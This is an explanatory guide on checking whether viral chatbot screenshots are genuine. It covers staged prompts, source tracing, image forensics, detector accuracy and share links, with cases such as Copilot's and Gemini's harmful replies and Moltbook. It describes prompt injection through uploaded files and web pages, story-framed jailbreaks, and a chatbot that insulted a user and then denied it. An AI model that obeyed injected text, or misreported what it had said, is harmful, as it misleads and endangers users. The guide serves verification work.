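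The disagreement was never settled, but secondary records repeat each side's account as fact. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the replies to prompt injection, text written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another AI-generated entry, the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), says that users also reported harmful replies in standard interactions. Someone who found only one of these entries would wrongly think the dispute was settled.

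### How much does provocation excuse?

Microsoft's defence relies on the reasonable principle that an answer somebody had to extract is weak evidence of how a chatbot normally behaves. Röttger and colleagues argue similarly that if a model picks a side on a questionnaire only when forced, its choice doesn't justify conclusions about the model. Role-play is even weaker evidence, because a chatbot that writes a convincing villain for a novelist is doing what it was asked to do.

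Fraser replied that offering such a product to everyone was "incredibly reckless and irresponsible". Gizmodo largely agreed, whether or not he had baited the chatbot. Real users ramble, lose their tempers and test limits out of curiosity. A person in distress might well send a long, confused message, and asking for no emojis is hardly an attack. Microsoft also decides what counts as using the service "as intended".

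Which argument is stronger depends on why the output matters. Hyrum Anderson, who has written a book about attacks on AI systems, told Bloomberg that a chatbot that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions might provide them as part of a story. A working recipe is just as dangerous in a story, so the user's provocation excuses very little. "I want to be alive" matters mainly as evidence about the chatbot, and it is weak evidence if the user asked the chatbot to speak as its repressed dark side. Copilot's reply to Fraser is more like the recipe because it could hurt a suicidal reader. How worrying it is depends on whether such a reader would plausibly write messages like Fraser's.

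Anyone who claims that the user provoked the answer, or that the product gave it too easily, needs the full prompt to prove it. In its statement, as Bloomberg and Gizmodo quote it, Microsoft identifies no particular prompt, so nobody can test the statement without the users' own records.

Researchers can measure how well a chatbot resists provocation when they know the prompts. Parikh tested 38 models on fixed four-turn scenes, including one in which the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. The oldest third of the models gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those released since mid-2025. Each scene used only one wording, so the percentages are rough, but every model faced the same pressure. Comparing two viral screenshots with unknown prompts can't show which chatbot is more robust.

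### Signs of missing context

Some clues are visible in the image:

- The answer refers to something that isn't there. It may begin "OK, I'll try" or "As I said", or accept a premise that nobody in the image has stated.
- The visible question depends on an earlier one, as in "And what would you do then?"
- The wishes or threats are conditional ("it would feel like this"), or the quotation starts just after the place where a condition would be.
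- The answer is a single word or a flat yes to a question that would normally get several sentences.
- The chatbot uses an unfamiliar name or an odd style. This often means role-play, but Sydney was Microsoft's own code name.
- The answer has nothing to do with the question. The steering could come from the user, a retrieved web page or the company.
- The top of the image cuts through a message, or there is no sign that the conversation starts there.

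These are only reasons to ask for more, and a well-staged conversation may have none of them.

### What to request from the poster

A request for "the context" usually gets a slightly taller screenshot. It's better to ask for specific things:

1. The entire conversation from the first message, including the part after the screenshot, with every prompt copied as text rather than retyped.
2. Any files, images or links that the user supplied.
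3. The custom instructions, personality setting and project instructions that applied at the time, and whether the user has changed them since.
4. Whether memory was on, what was in the saved memories, and any list of sources the app shows for that answer.
5. The product, the model and the mode, such as Copilot's Creative mode, with the date, time and time zone.
6. Whether the user edited a prompt, regenerated an answer or deleted anything, and how many attempts it took.
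7. Whether any message vanished while the chatbot was writing it, as happened to Roose, and whether the user recorded it.
8. The original image file.

The poster may have good reasons to withhold parts of a conversation, particularly one about health or a relationship. The poster can then black out names and private details but should leave every message in place, so that the checker can see where text is missing and how much.

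## Tracing and examining the image

A checker usually finds a chatbot screenshot as a copy of a copy, posted by an account that had nothing to do with the conversation. People screenshot posts for practical reasons, such as moving them between platforms or controlling how they look, according to *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026). But a screenshot has no link back to its source, so the checker has to trace it. The source is worth tracing before examining the image itself, because the search may lead to the person who has the conversation, or to a joke account.

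### Finding the first post

Most of the established advice was written for tweets. In a guide for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring first checks the timeline of the account that supposedly posted the tweet. He then uses Twitter's advanced search, web archives (in case the account deleted the tweet), reverse image search and a search for news reports. He demonstrates this on a fake he made, dated 7 September, in which the BBC's breaking news account announces that President Biden will resign. Advanced search finds no tweet from that account containing "Biden" between 24 August and 21 September, and a real announcement would have reached the BBC's website within minutes.

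These methods transfer only partly to chatbots, because a private chat has no public original. Investigators can't search a stranger's ChatGPT history by date, web archives don't hold it, and other newsrooms won't independently report an ordinary chat. Failing to find the original is therefore strong evidence against a screenshot of a tweet from a major news account, but hardly any evidence against a chatbot screenshot. Grok's replies on X are an exception because they are public posts, so the tweet methods apply in full. For other chatbot screenshots, a search can at best identify who first posted the image.

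A sensible order of work is:

1. Save the copy in hand, with its address and the time, and archive the page. Posts disappear once people start asking about them.
2. Search for the words. Farris and Nelson cite a colleague, Bradford, who found that the most efficient searches for a tweet used only its first 50 characters. Chatbot answers often open with stock phrases, so an odd sentence from the middle may work better.
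3. Run a reverse image search on more than one service, and look for the earliest copy and the tallest one. A taller copy may contain the prompt that somebody cropped out. The earliest result is only the earliest copy that the service has indexed.
4. Read the profile and older posts of the account that seems to have posted first.
5. Search fact-checking sites for the quotation, and web archives for the post and any deleted replies in which the poster explained it.
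6. Ask that person for the original image file, along with the conversation.

The profile of the account that first posted an image can quickly show that the image is a joke. In November 2025, an image spread of a thank-you note supposedly from the singer Addison Rae to the Grammys, ending with a request that ChatGPT fix the grammar "but keep the vibe pls". Schenk, in *Addison Rae Did NOT Leave ChatGPT Prompt In Grammys Thank You Note*, traced it to an X account called Drop Pop, whose profile says "all content is satirical and not factual". Copies of the image did not include that disclaimer. The lack of a disclaimer on a profile doesn't show that an image is real, because many joke accounts never label themselves.

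The fact that a famous person or institution shared an image is not evidence that it is genuine. Sardarizadeh describes a fabricated tweet in which Nobuo Kishi, an adviser to Japan's prime minister, appeared to blame Ukraine for targeting the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The Russian embassy in London shared it as genuine, and Kishi then confirmed he had never posted it. The podcast host Joe Rogan shared a fake CNN tweet about the actor Steven Seagal fighting for Russia. A reverse image search for the CNN tweet leads straight to fact-checks, which is the best result the method can give. The search will return nothing for an image that is new or that nobody has investigated.

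Researchers have tried to automate parts of this search, but their scores are easy to misread. Farris and Nelson wrote a script that reads the text in a screenshot of Twitter posts, picks out the dates and usernames, and works out how many posts and authors the image contains. On 75 screenshots they had labelled by hand, it achieved an F1 score of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision, here 0.79, is the share of the images the script put in a category that belonged there. Recall, here 0.82, is the share of the images belonging in a category that the script put there.

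The categories were single posts, threads by one author and exchanges between several authors, so the score measures how well the script sorted images by structure. It doesn't measure whether the posts were real, and a fake sorted correctly would count as a success. The score is also weak evidence of how well the script sorts, because it appears to be a plain average of the three categories. One category, with only four images and a score of 0.60, would then count as much as the 53 single posts, which scored 0.96. On a separate measure, the script matched each author, date and text correctly in 73 per cent of the images.

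### Moltbook

Screenshots from Moltbook were easier to check than most chatbot screenshots because the posts were public. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for their owners. Humans were only supposed to watch. Reason (2026) recounts that within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and proposing a language that humans could not read, and the New York Post announced that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall".

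Harlan Stewart looked up the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. He linked two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI*. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so he had no obvious reason to play the posts down.

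The marketing link gives the owners a motive, because a post about an agent wanting a private channel is good advertising for an app that provides one. But the link doesn't show who wrote the post. An owner could have typed it, told the agent what to write about, or left the agent running. Stewart told the Associated Press that the site's content was probably a mixture of these. If an owner instructed the agent, the post is closest to a staged conversation, and the screenshot shows it accurately. 9to5Mac goes further than the evidence when it calls all three screenshots fake.

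The third screenshot is the most likely to be fabricated, since a public post should be findable. But a search can't show whether a post never existed or was deleted, and Reason says only that it "may have never existed". An archived copy of the page from the right hour would have helped.

Even finding the post would have proved less than usual. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz was able to obtain credentials that let him pose as any agent on the site. He could also edit any existing post. For as long as that hole was open, a live post that matched a screenshot word for word did not show that an agent had written it, or that it had read that way a day earlier. Impostors didn't need the hole either. A Wired reporter found it fairly easy to pass as a bot with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What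 the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human from machine activity by the timing of posts. Agents built with OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook accounts, wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. When an owner tells an agent to post right away, the post breaks that rhythm. Li measured the rhythm with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 12 minutes, 6 minutes, 9 hours, 18 minutes and 11 hours have nearly the same average but give more than 1. Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running by itself and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

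Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes:

| Theme | Timing of the first account |
|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular (above 1) |
| "Crustafarianism", the agents' religion | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) |
| A secret language | Too few posts to classify |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Too few posts to classify |

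None of the six came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but six cases are weak evidence for that. Only 26.5 per cent of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to classify were clearly autonomous (below 0.5). If the four classifiable first accounts had been drawn at random from that group, there would have been about a 29 per cent chance that none was clearly autonomous (0.735 to the fourth power). Li also acknowledges that an account can post irregularly because its server is unreliable or its settings are unusual. And the first account to use a keyword may not be the one in the screenshot that people shared.

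Li has other evidence that the timing measure detects a real difference between accounts. Accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional material and more often belonged to owners with no followers on X. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced everyone to log their agents in again, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. That higher figure may partly reflect the shutdown itself, which left a very long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after it. Unless somebody removes that gap, it raises the coefficient.

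The method couldn't classify two of the themes, including the secret language, which is the theme closest to Stewart's three screenshots. Li traced the affectionate references to "my human" to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today".

### Layout, names and dates

If tracing doesn't settle the question, the checker can examine the image itself. Layouts vary between users and app versions, so the most useful comparison is a screenshot of the same product from the same week, on the same kind of device and in the same language, preferably from somebody with no interest in the dispute. Today's version of the app on the checker's own phone is a poor substitute. Critics objected to the layout of the image in which ChatGPT appeared to message a user first, but the strength of such objections depends on the screenshot used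 for comparison.

Model and feature names are easier to date than layouts, because companies publish release notes with the dates when they became available. Spelling matters too, including hyphens and capitals, because the app prints the same label every time and a forger typing it from memory may get it wrong.

Even an unedited screenshot can show a misleading name at the top of the window. Some viral "chatbot" screenshots show a messaging app, where the name and picture belong to a contact, and anyone can save a friend's number under the name "ChatGPT". *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a study of how online platforms handle reports of abuse, points out that conversation windows mostly display a username and avatar instead of a full account identifier, so a fake account can copy both. A checker should identify the app before comparing the image with anything.

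The phone's clock, a "Yesterday" heading in the sidebar, the model label and any event the answer mentions should all fit the date the poster gives for the conversation. An answer that refers to something that happened later rules out that date, but the conversation may still be real, because people misremember dates and phones abroad show a different time.

Code in an image deserves particular attention because computer formats have strict rules that anyone can check, while ordinary prose can be very odd and still be genuine.

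### The "Russian troll" error message

On 18 June 2024, an account on X that had been arguing with another user posted what looked like an error message. The message seemed to show that a Russian speaker was running the account through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had run out of credit. It included an instruction in Russian: "You will argue in support of the Trump administration on Twitter, speak English". Readers took the account for a propaganda bot that had accidentally posted its instructions.

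OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) points out that the message got the model's name wrong and that its snippet of code was not valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. JSON requires double quotation marks around names and text values, so {"status": "expired"} is valid but {status: "expired"} is not. Programs that write JSON with standard tools get this right every time, but a person imitating the format often doesn't. A checker can test the text in seconds with a free JSON validator.

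Broken JSON is good evidence that a person typed the message, but it isn't proof. A bot usually has a small program between the model and X, and a careless programmer could have caused it to print a malformed message with a misspelt model name. A notice about expired credit would come from such a program or from OpenAI's servers anyway, since a language model doesn't handle billing. Valid JSON would have proved even less, because anyone can type it correctly.

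OpenAI also had evidence that no outsider could get. It found the OpenAI account behind the X account and could see the user's prompts. OpenAI's models had written earlier posts by the supposed troll, so readers who suspected a machine were partly right. But the user had mainly told the models to be argumentative, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat, and the prompts showed no consistent ideology. OpenAI concluded that somebody had apparently written the error message by hand, that the activity probably originated in the United States, and that the purpose seemed to be to bait people. It banned the account.

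The hoax spread through posts about the original post, which had only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes when OpenAI's screenshot of it was taken. Those later posts drew thousands of retweets and spread at least a thousand times further than the original. The story also reached LinkedIn, Reddit and journalists, who sent OpenAI questions. OpenAI places the hoax at the upper end of Category 3, close to Category 4, on the Breakout Scale, which ranks how far influence operations spread. A search for the most popular version would have found a commentator's copy, so finding the source meant sorting by date and looking for a post with almost no likes.

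### The image file

The original file can hold information that a reposted copy has lost. Phones and computers normally save a screenshot at the exact pixel dimensions of the screen or window, often as a PNG, which keeps every pixel unchanged. If the dimensions fit the phone the poster claims to own, the file is consistent with their story. A file with unusual dimensions has probably passed through a messaging app or an editor.

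Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture, such as its creation time or the name of the software that saved it. It can contradict a poster's account, for example if the file is two days older than the conversation it supposedly records. But many platforms remove metadata on upload, free tools can rewrite it, and the name of an image editor may only mean that the poster blacked out a surname. Even metadata that matches the poster's account confirms at most when and on what device somebody took the screenshot, not whether the chatbot wrote the words in it.

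Compression analysis looks for parts of an image with different compression histories. JPEG, the usual format for shared pictures, divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off fine detail in each. If someone pastes a new word into a JPEG and saves it again, the old areas have been rounded twice and the new word once. Error-level analysis tries to show this difference by saving the picture again at a known quality and mapping how much each part changes.

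Error level analysis works poorly on chat screenshots. Sharp edges change more than flat areas when an image is saved as a JPEG, so the map is bright around every letter, which a beginner mistakes for tampering. Only similar words in the same size and style can be compared fairly. A PNG that has never been a JPEG has no JPEG compression history to analyse, and repeated reposting can erase the difference between edited and original areas in a JPEG. The technique also can't detect an edit made in the browser's developer tools, because that leaves no splice in the image.

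Content credentials are signed statements that a tool attaches to an image when creating it. They name the tool and can list later edits, and software can detect whether anyone has altered the signed file. OpenAI attaches them to pictures from its image generators. If a supposed ChatGPT screenshot carries a valid credential from an image generator, the checker can treat it as fake without further tests.

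The absence of a credential is almost no help in judging whether a screenshot is real. Most real screenshots have never had one, and a forger can remove one by taking a screenshot of the generated picture, which creates a new file. Even a valid credential from a trustworthy phone would authenticate only the capture, so a screenshot of a false page could still carry one.

### Trained detectors

Detectors are programs trained on large collections of real and fake images to tell the two apart. Most of the training images have been photographs, and text causes the detectors to make mistakes. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test of 20,000 text-heavy images, half of them AI-generated, that included screenshots, news pages and documents in 28 languages. They removed all metadata and saved every image in the same format so that no detector could rely on those clues. None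 of the 17 methods they tried reached 80 per cent accuracy.

The detectors fail in different ways, which overall accuracy doesn't show. The table gives the two error rates that matter to a checker, for several methods and for one method after ordinary damage to the image.

| Method and condition | AI-generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAPL, the best detector | 76.2% | 17.5% |
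| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 50.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| DFFreq | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| DFFreq after JPEG compression | 0% | 0% |
| DFFreq with the ripple pattern of a photographed screen | 90.3% | 80.7% |

The detector DFFreq looks for unusual fine patterns that image generators leave behind. Letters also consist of fine patterns, which obscure that signal. Its accuracy was 94.3 per cent on the images with the least text and 56.5 per cent on those with the most. Compression removed whatever signal it had been using, and it classified every image as real. The ripples in photographs of a monitor had nearly the opposite effect. A checker who ran DFFreq on two copies of the same screenshot could get two confident but worthless answers that contradict each other.

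The reliability of a detector's verdict also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that 10 of every 100 chatbot screenshots reaching a newsroom come from an image generator, and that GAPL performs as it did in the test. It will flag about eight of the 10 fakes and about 16 of the 90 others, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. GPT-5.4 wrongly flags fewer images, but an image it passes as real still has about a 7 per cent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 10 per cent before the check.

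*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on pictures from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image model. NPR, a detector that examines how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, caught 81 per cent of the fakes with few false alarms. It caught only 24.7 per cent in *TextFake*, which also included fakes from GPT-Image-2. File formats may explain part of the gap. In *TextRich*, the generated images were PNG files, while some of the real ones, including screenshots of app interfaces, were JPEGs. The images in *TextFake* had all been converted to lightly compressed JPEG. When Wang and colleagues compressed their own images more heavily, at a quality setting of 65, NPR caught almost none of the fakes.

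The most encouraging result came from Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that can read images. It caught 61 per cent of the fake interface screenshots and wrongly flagged only five of 1,000 real ones. A flag from such a tool would deserve attention, but the real screenshots came from a 2020 collection of mobile app designs, so the model might partly have been distinguishing old designs from new ones.

These two tests cover images that a model generated whole. *So-Fake* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested pictures in which only one region was false, which is closer to an edited screenshot. Each detector had to sort images from social media into three groups: real, fully generated and locally altered. When the fakes came from generators absent from its training data, the researchers' own system scored highest, averaging 72.0 per cent across the groups, where guessing would give 33. It recognised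 94.0 per cent of the real images but only 50.8 per cent of the altered ones. Its average fell to 65.9 per cent when the researchers imitated the resizing and recompression that images undergo as they move between platforms.

Even those figures probably overstate how well the system would detect edited chatbot screenshots. Huang and colleagues sorted their images into 12 subjects, such as faces, food, vehicles and signs, but not screenshots. They used AI editing tools to replace objects in photographs. Deleting the word "not" from a line of black text is a smaller change, which the system was not trained to detect.

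If a detector finds no manipulation, the screenshot could still show an edited page, come from a template site, or be cropped or staged. If the detector flags the original file, that is a good reason to press the poster for the conversation, but a flag on a much-copied version is barely a reason to do so.

### Asking a chatbot about the image

Many people now skip these checks and ask a chatbot whether a picture is genuine. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how well this works, using claims it was already checking. Before publishing each article, its reporters put a neutral question that a reader might ask to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT misidentified an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real one from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok also misidentified an AI image of burning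 ambulances as a photograph of a real arson attack in London.

The opposite mistake also occurred when Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Someone who wanted to dismiss a real chatbot screenshot could post a similar verdict as proof that it was fake.

Without a total, the 39 errors don't give an error rate, and they include false claims about text and politics as well as images. OpenAI said that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. That could matter a good deal, since a model that can't open the picture has only the surrounding claims to go on. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about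 the errors, so Gemini may have found Full Fact's published articles, and no such article exists when a chatbot screenshot first goes viral.

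## Share links, exports and live demonstrations

Most checks on an image end with a request to let somebody else see the conversation. The poster can do this most easily by creating a share link. When the checker opens it, the provider's server sends the text directly to the checker's computer. Edits the poster made to a browser page or an image file can't affect that text, so a link is much better evidence than a screenshot.

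Before ChatGPT had share links, a user posted *Feature Request to OpenAI* on a forum, asking for a way to prove that conversations were genuine. The user wanted "to not have to constantly track in my head" how likely each one was to be fake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* now describes links as a replacement for "the old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots".

If the words in a screenshot also appear at a genuine share link, the chatbot almost certainly produced them. The link is weaker evidence of what led the chatbot to produce them, because the conversation's owner decides how much to share and the provider leaves out some of the context.

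The checker should look at the address before reading the page. A forger can register a domain that resembles the provider's, and even the real domain doesn't fully authenticate a page. On 29 May 2026, the company Push Security disclosed an attack it called LLMShare. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs*, the attackers used their own code in shared pages on ChatGPT's real domain, with "/s/" in the address, to display a fake outage notice urging visitors to download an app. The same method could presumably display a fake conversation.

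OpenAI says that links to conversations have "/share/" after the domain and that "/s/" is for scheduled tasks. But ChatGPT's *Verify Image Claim* (2026), a shared chat from August, has an "/s/" address. A checker who receives an "/s/" link should ask for a "/share/" link to the whole conversation.

### What the links include

The three big chatbots have different rules, which the table compares. Every row except the last covers personal accounts. The sources are OpenAI's and Google's help pages and Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and *Share and unshare chats*. Google's page still uses an old name for its paid plan, so some details on the page may be out of date.

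| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it covers | The whole conversation or one response | The whole chat or one prompt and response | All messages up to the moment of sharing |
| Uploaded files | Supported images and files can appear | Images appear | Left out |
| Later messages | Left out until the owner updates the link | Left out | Left out until the owner updates the snapshot |
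| Expiry | None | Six months, by default | None mentioned |
| What else removes it | The owner deletes the link, the conversation or the account | The owner deletes the link or any part of the chat | The owner turns off sharing |
| Work accounts | Only members of the same workspace can open it | Off unless an administrator allows it | No public links on Team and Enterprise plans |

Among smaller services, Duck.ai has links that expire after 30 days, according to DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*, while Mistral says users of its chatbot Le Chat can't revoke a link.

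A poster who says they can't provide a link may be telling the truth if they used Gemini at work (last row of the table). In March 2026, Google (2026) announced that administrators could let employees share Gemini chats publicly, but it left the option off by default.

The page behind a share link can also change after a checker has read it. ChatGPT and Claude share a frozen snapshot of the conversation, but the owner can replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* adds that the owner can rewrite the title and that the address typically stays the same. Two people who open the same ChatGPT link a week apart may unknowingly see different pages. A title such as "Homework help" is not evidence of how the conversation began, because the owner may have written it.

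The biggest gap is custom instructions, which ChatGPT's links omit. It is less clear whether the shared page shows that the user had set any. In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone asked about a shared chat in which ChatGPT was helping to debug code, then insulted the user in Turkish with a racist obscenity and denied having done so. Someone replied that a shared page displays a message at the top if the user had custom instructions, and that this page had no such message. If that was right, the missing message was good evidence against the simplest kind of staging, which is to use custom instructions to produce the insult.

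A checker shouldn't rely on this warning now. OpenAI's current help pages on sharing and on custom instructions don't mention it, and a forum reply isn't a promise from the company. A checker can test this by writing a custom instruction in a spare account, sharing a chat, and opening the link in a private browser window. Unless the warning appears there, its absence from someone else's page isn't evidence that the chat had no custom instructions.

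Gemini's shared links can give viewers slightly more information. A Gem is a customised version of Gemini with its own standing instructions. According to Google, a chat shared from a Gem shows the Gem's name, and the owner can choose to include its instructions. If they aren't included, a checker should ask for them. Anthropic's pages on sharing don't mention custom instructions or memory, so checkers should assume that a Claude link leaves out both.

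An uploaded file can also influence a chatbot's answer without appearing in the shared link. Suppose somebody uploads a document containing an instruction for Claude to answer every question as a film villain, and then types, "Please read this. Can I switch you off?" Anyone with the link can see the question and the alarming answer but not the document. Claude's links also leave out raw data retrieved from connected services, so an instruction hidden in a web page or an email could have the same effect.

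Links also leave out abandoned branches, at least in the ordinary view, and can't restore a message that the owner deleted before sharing. A small puzzle became an international story in September 2024 because of that last limitation.

### "Did you just message me first?"

On a Sunday that month, a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation that opened with a message from the chatbot: "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" SentuBill asked whether it had just messaged first, and the response was "Yes, I did!"

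The layout looked wrong to anyone who knew ChatGPT, because its conversations start with a message from the user and this one had nothing above the chatbot's greeting. Lifehacker's *Was ChatGPT Really Starting Conversations With Users?* at first assumed that somebody had made the image in Photoshop. Others thought OpenAI was testing a feature to keep users engaged, or saw a connection with o1, a model it had released days earlier.

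But SentuBill had also posted a share link, and the page matched the screenshot. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* reports that some publications announced they had "confirmed" the exchange by reading the log on ChatGPT's website.

Benjamin de Kraker, an AI developer, then showed in a video on X how to make a very similar page. He used custom instructions to make ChatGPT open with a particular question when he sent his first message. After the question appeared, he deleted his message, which left the question at the top of the chat. Anyone who opened a link to that conversation would see a chat that ChatGPT seemed to have started.

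De Kraker's video showed that the link couldn't rule this out, but it didn't show that SentuBill had done it. The publications had good evidence that ChatGPT wrote the greeting, but they also treated it as evidence that nothing had come before the greeting.

OpenAI told Tangermann the next day that it had fixed a fault that made ChatGPT appear to start conversations. The model was responding to a message that "didn't send properly and appeared blank", and it either gave a generic reply or drew on its memory of the user. Memory would explain the question about high school if SentuBill had mentioned the new school in an earlier chat. Lifehacker's writer found no comment from SentuBill on whether memory was switched on.

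In the statement Tangermann quotes, OpenAI confirms the fault but doesn't mention SentuBill's conversation. The fault is still the more likely explanation, because it produces this kind of opening without any effort from the user. Other people also reported it, including one who said ChatGPT had asked about symptoms they had described to it a week earlier, though a comment under a viral story is weak evidence.

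Under either explanation, ChatGPT was answering a message that readers couldn't see, either because it had been deleted or because it was blank, and the resulting pages look alike. SentuBill's custom instructions and saved memories, or OpenAI's own record of the conversation, might have shown which it was.

Similar reports appeared again in December 2025. Cubbins, writing for the technology site PiunikaWeb, described screenshots from the iPhone app in which ChatGPT opened a chat by offering help with "worldbuilding". When the user asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it "cannot initiate contact", the opposite of what it had told SentuBill. Cubbins thought a bug was the likeliest cause, perhaps the same one as before. But by then ChatGPT also had features that could start an interaction. Tasks could run prompts on a schedule and send notifications, and Pulse delivered daily updates based on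 memory and past chats. A chat that opened with a message from the chatbot, which was suspicious in 2024, could therefore be normal behavior by late 2025.

### Gemini's "please die"

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults, with his sister, Sumedha, sitting beside him. After answering normally, Gemini produced a paragraph of abuse addressed to "you, human", which ended, "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please."

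That paragraph by itself would have been poor evidence, since a user could easily have asked for it. But Information Age reports that Sumedha Reddy posted a public link along with the screenshots, so anyone could read the earlier part of the conversation. Morales says in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that the reply came after about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly people, none related to death or the user's worth. One reader commented under the article that he could easily have imagined goading a chatbot into such a reply until he saw the image showing the prompt.

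The link made the innocent explanation more plausible but didn't end the argument. In *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, Al-Sibai describes two theories: that the user had built a Gem designed to misbehave, or that he had somehow inserted a message and hidden it. Readers of Morales's article raised a third, that the user had given Gemini extra prompts by voice. If Google's current rule on Gems already applied then, the shared chat would have shown the Gem's name, which counts against the first theory. The link can't confirm or rule out the other two.

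Google commented on the specific reply, whereas OpenAI had described a type of fault. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was one of them. It said the reply had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. This is strong confirmation that Gemini wrote the words. Unlike Microsoft in the Copilot dispute that February, Google didn't blame the user. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* also includes Reddy's denial that he had done anything to provoke the reply. However, CBS News says Google did not answer specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a response, so the cause remained unresolved.

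Gemini lets people continue a shared chat in their own accounts, and strangers soon did so with this one. PPC Land describes screenshots in which a user answered, "But I don't want to", and Gemini drafted replies that again encouraged suicide. These replies also reached the public as screenshots, and they are poor evidence of what caused the original abusive paragraph, because that paragraph was now part of the context.

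Google told Information Age that it was "working to disable further sharing or continuation of this conversation" while it investigated. Google had a good reason, given what people were doing with the chat, but this meant that the company under criticism could remove the best public evidence about the incident.

### Saving a link before it disappears

A checker should save a shared page as soon as they find it, before contacting the poster or the company, because deleting a chat also breaks its link. A poster may delete the chat out of nervousness, or while tidying their history without realising that the link depends on it. In the thread about the Turkish insult, one participant suggested that a poster might delete a chat after learning that viewers could see a notice about custom instructions.

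A web archive can save the page without saving the conversation. One automated copy of *Verify Image Claim* has the title, menus and login buttons but none of the chat, probably because the browser loads the conversation after the page opens and the copying program didn't wait for it. After archiving a link, the checker should open the archived copy and confirm that it includes the first and last messages.

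It also makes sense to keep:

- a PDF and full-length screenshots of the page, with the complete address and the time;
- the text itself, copied and pasted, for searching and for comparison with later versions;
- a second archived copy a day or two later, in case the owner updates the link.

Some chatbots, though not Claude, also let the checker continue the shared conversation, which puts a copy in the checker's own account. OpenAI and Google both say that these copies survive when the owner deletes the link. The continued copy will contain at least one new message, so the checker should make the other records first.

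The exact address is worth recording even if the page is already gone, because archives file their copies by address. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Reddy case, *Incident 845*, includes the link, probably for a similar reason. Search engines are not much help in finding a lost page. OpenAI briefly let users make shared chats discoverable through Google but withdrew the option because people were sharing things by accident, according to its statement in Search Engine Land. Anthropic asks search engines not to list shared Claude chats.

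Archiving somebody's conversation makes it permanent, and the person may later regret having shared it. If the chat is about an illness or a marriage and hardly anyone has seen the link, a private copy is enough.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The first thing to request is a link to the whole conversation. The request should say "whole" because ChatGPT may have a share button under each answer, which may share only that answer. The button at the top of the conversation shares everything so far. In Gemini, the poster has to choose "Entire chat" to share all of it.

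A poster who doesn't want a public link can share a Claude conversation with one email address. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, only the invited person can open it, and the page shows the sharer's name. ChatGPT's links are anonymous by default, and Google doesn't add the sharer's name to Gemini's.

A share link posted with the screenshot is stronger evidence than one created after someone has accused the poster of faking it, because a forger can produce a real conversation to match a fake screenshot within a day. For example, they can write a custom instruction that says, "If I ask whether I can switch you off, reply: No. I would stop you." They then ask the question, delete the instruction and share the chat. The link is genuine and its text matches the screenshot, but the conversation took place after the screenshot was posted, and the link may not show when.

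The next request should therefore be a live video call, as soon as possible and with little notice, so that the owner has less time to prepare. The owner shares their screen, and the checker decides what to open:

1. The owner finds the conversation in the sidebar, opens it and reloads the page.
2. The owner scrolls slowly to the first message and back down, past the end of what the screenshot shows.
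3. The owner opens the custom instructions, the personality setting, the saved memories and the instructions of any project that contains the chat.
4. The owner creates a fresh share link and pastes it into the call, and the checker opens it on their own computer.

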